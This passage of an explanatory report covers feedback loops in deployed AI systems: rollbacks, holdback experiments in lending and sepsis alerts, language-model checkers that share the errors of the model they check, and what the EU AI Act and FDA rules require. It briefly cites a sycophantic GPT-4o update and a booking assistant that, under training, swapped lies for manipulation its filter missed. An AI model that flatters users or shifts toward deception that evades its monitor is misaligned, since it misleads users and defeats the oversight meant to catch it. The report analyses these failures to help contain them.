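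Rolling back to an earlier version is often the fastest way to stop the harm. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day. But a rollback usually restores only one layer. Suppose the shop's error has reached 32 points after ten months and the developers bring back the original model. The handbook still adds 16 points and the old web page another 2, so the error falls only to 18. If monthly fine-tuning on the logs then resumes, the error passes 32 points again in the fourth month.

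To do better, the shop would also have to restore the old handbook and remove the affected logs, which is much easier if it has marked where each one came from. Even then, staff who have given the 14-day answer for months may keep giving it from memory.

Rolling back a faulty version also doesn't fix a later model that has already learned from it. OpenAI retired the personality that had spread references to goblins, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. A company therefore needs to know which later models were trained on a version's output, as well as how to switch that version off.

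### Harm to patients and users

The most serious objection to holdback groups is that they can withhold something people need. In the sepsis example, blood pressure fell in 60% of patients without early treatment and in 20% with it. By Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula, a dozen patients in each group might be enough to show the effect, but about five of the untreated patients would have a drop in blood pressure that treatment would have prevented. A hospital that already knows the treatment has this effect has no good reason to run the test.

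The case is different when nobody knows whether the alert adds anything to doctors' own judgement, or whether its false alarms do more harm than its warnings do good. A hospital could introduce the alert in one ward after another, in random order, so that every ward eventually gets it and those still waiting serve as a comparison. Or it could randomise only patients close to the alert's threshold, where the right decision is least clear, though it would learn little about anyone else. Assigning predictions by coin toss is much harder to justify, because doctors would get no warning about half the patients at highest risk. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such tests can be ethically doubtful or too expensive in health care.

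Exploration can also do harm, though sometimes only a little. On Bing, it slightly increased the number of prominent ads, while clicks and revenue did not change significantly. Those results don't include any later effect on users annoyed by the extra ads. The bank's exploration does more harm. Its 50 random loans led to 15 defaults, compared with about 5 for the same number of ordinary loans, and defaults hurt the borrowers as well as the bank. The bank could make the random loans smaller, but people may repay small loans at a different rate, so the results would be less useful for setting policy on large ones.

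### Checkers that share the model's errors

Many companies use one language model to check another because human checks are slow and expensive. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, only 4% of wrong answers get past both. If the second checker is a copy of the first and misses the same answers, 20% still get past, the same as with one checker.

Experiments show that model-based checks can be weak. GPT-4 became only slightly more accurate when Wu and colleagues simply asked it to reconsider its answers, and Xiong and colleagues' driving agent did worse when a language model chose which runs to store than when the agent stored no new runs. Some of the misses may have come from errors that the model and its checker shared, but these results don't show how many, since a checker can also miss errors for other reasons.

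Training can shift a system's errors toward those its checker misses. For example, Williams and colleagues' booking assistant replaced its lies with a kind of manipulation that the filter often missed. A checker that starts with different blind spots from the system can therefore end up missing most of the remaining errors.

A checker built on the same model may still be useful. Wu and colleagues' more careful correction procedure raised accuracy far more than the simple request did. Tools help even more, because whether a program crashes doesn't depend on the checker's judgment.

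A company can measure the overlap by giving both checkers a set of known errors. If each checker misses 20% of the errors, but the second misses 70% of those that the first missed, 14% will get past both, instead of the 4% expected if their misses were independent. The set should include mistakes that the main model has made in real use, because invented ones may be easier to recognise. People who haven't worked with the model need to find those mistakes, or the set will leave out the ones that everyone in the loop has come to accept.

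### What EU and US law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after their release (the text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page). Developers must design these systems so that biased outputs are as unlikely as possible to affect later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops. The same paragraph requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems.

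The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Most systems released before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank might argue that retraining an old model on new data doesn't change its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

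The wording is also less clear about a model that developers retrain offline and release again each month than about one that updates itself in use, which clearly continues to learn. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 more generally. Providers of high-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring them after release. The Commission must publish guidance on this, with a template, by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

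A separate rule, Article 50(2), requires providers to add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images, audio and video. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The rule's purpose is transparency, but the marks could also help developers keep generated material out of training data if the marks survive copying and editing.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates changes to AI in medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets it instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) covers manual and automatic updates, and suggests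 limiting how far automatic updates can change the device. The recommendations aren't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan may need a new submission.

Several of the recommendations would help contain a loop. The manufacturer should keep test data separate from training data and compare each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Comparing with the original can reveal a gradual decline. If accuracy falls by half a point with each update, no single drop looks alarming, but after ten updates the device is five points less accurate than the original. If a change fails its test and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

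Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) authorised between 2023 and 2025 had one. Manufacturers of the other devices still need a new submission for each significant change.

| Loop | Does the EU clause on feedback loops apply? | Does an FDA change control plan apply? |
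|---|---|---|
| A lending model that learns from its own loans | Yes, from 2 December 2027, if it continues to learn in use | No |
| A sepsis alert that its manufacturer retrains | Generally yes, from 2 August 2028, if it continues to learn in use | Yes, if the manufacturer has one |
| A radiotherapy model that nobody retrains | No, only the general duty of resilience | No, because the device doesn't change |
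| Software that forecasts where crime will occur | Probably not, because the police uses in Annex III concern individual people | No |
| A general chatbot trained on users' ratings | Usually not, because it isn't high-risk | No |
| A shop's assistant that learns from its own notes | Usually not, because it isn't high-risk | No |

Even where the rules apply, a system could meet their testing requirements with labels that its own loop has distorted. Article 15 requires developers to declare a system's accuracy but doesn't specify where the labels must come from. The FDA asks for separate test data, preferably from other hospitals. But if those hospitals also use the sepsis alert, successful treatment will make its correct warnings look like false alarms there too. A reviewer could still object, because the FDA asks whether the labels come from the best available method for establishing the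 truth. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists new frameworks for evaluating devices in real use among the agency's priorities for 2026, which could address the problem more directly.
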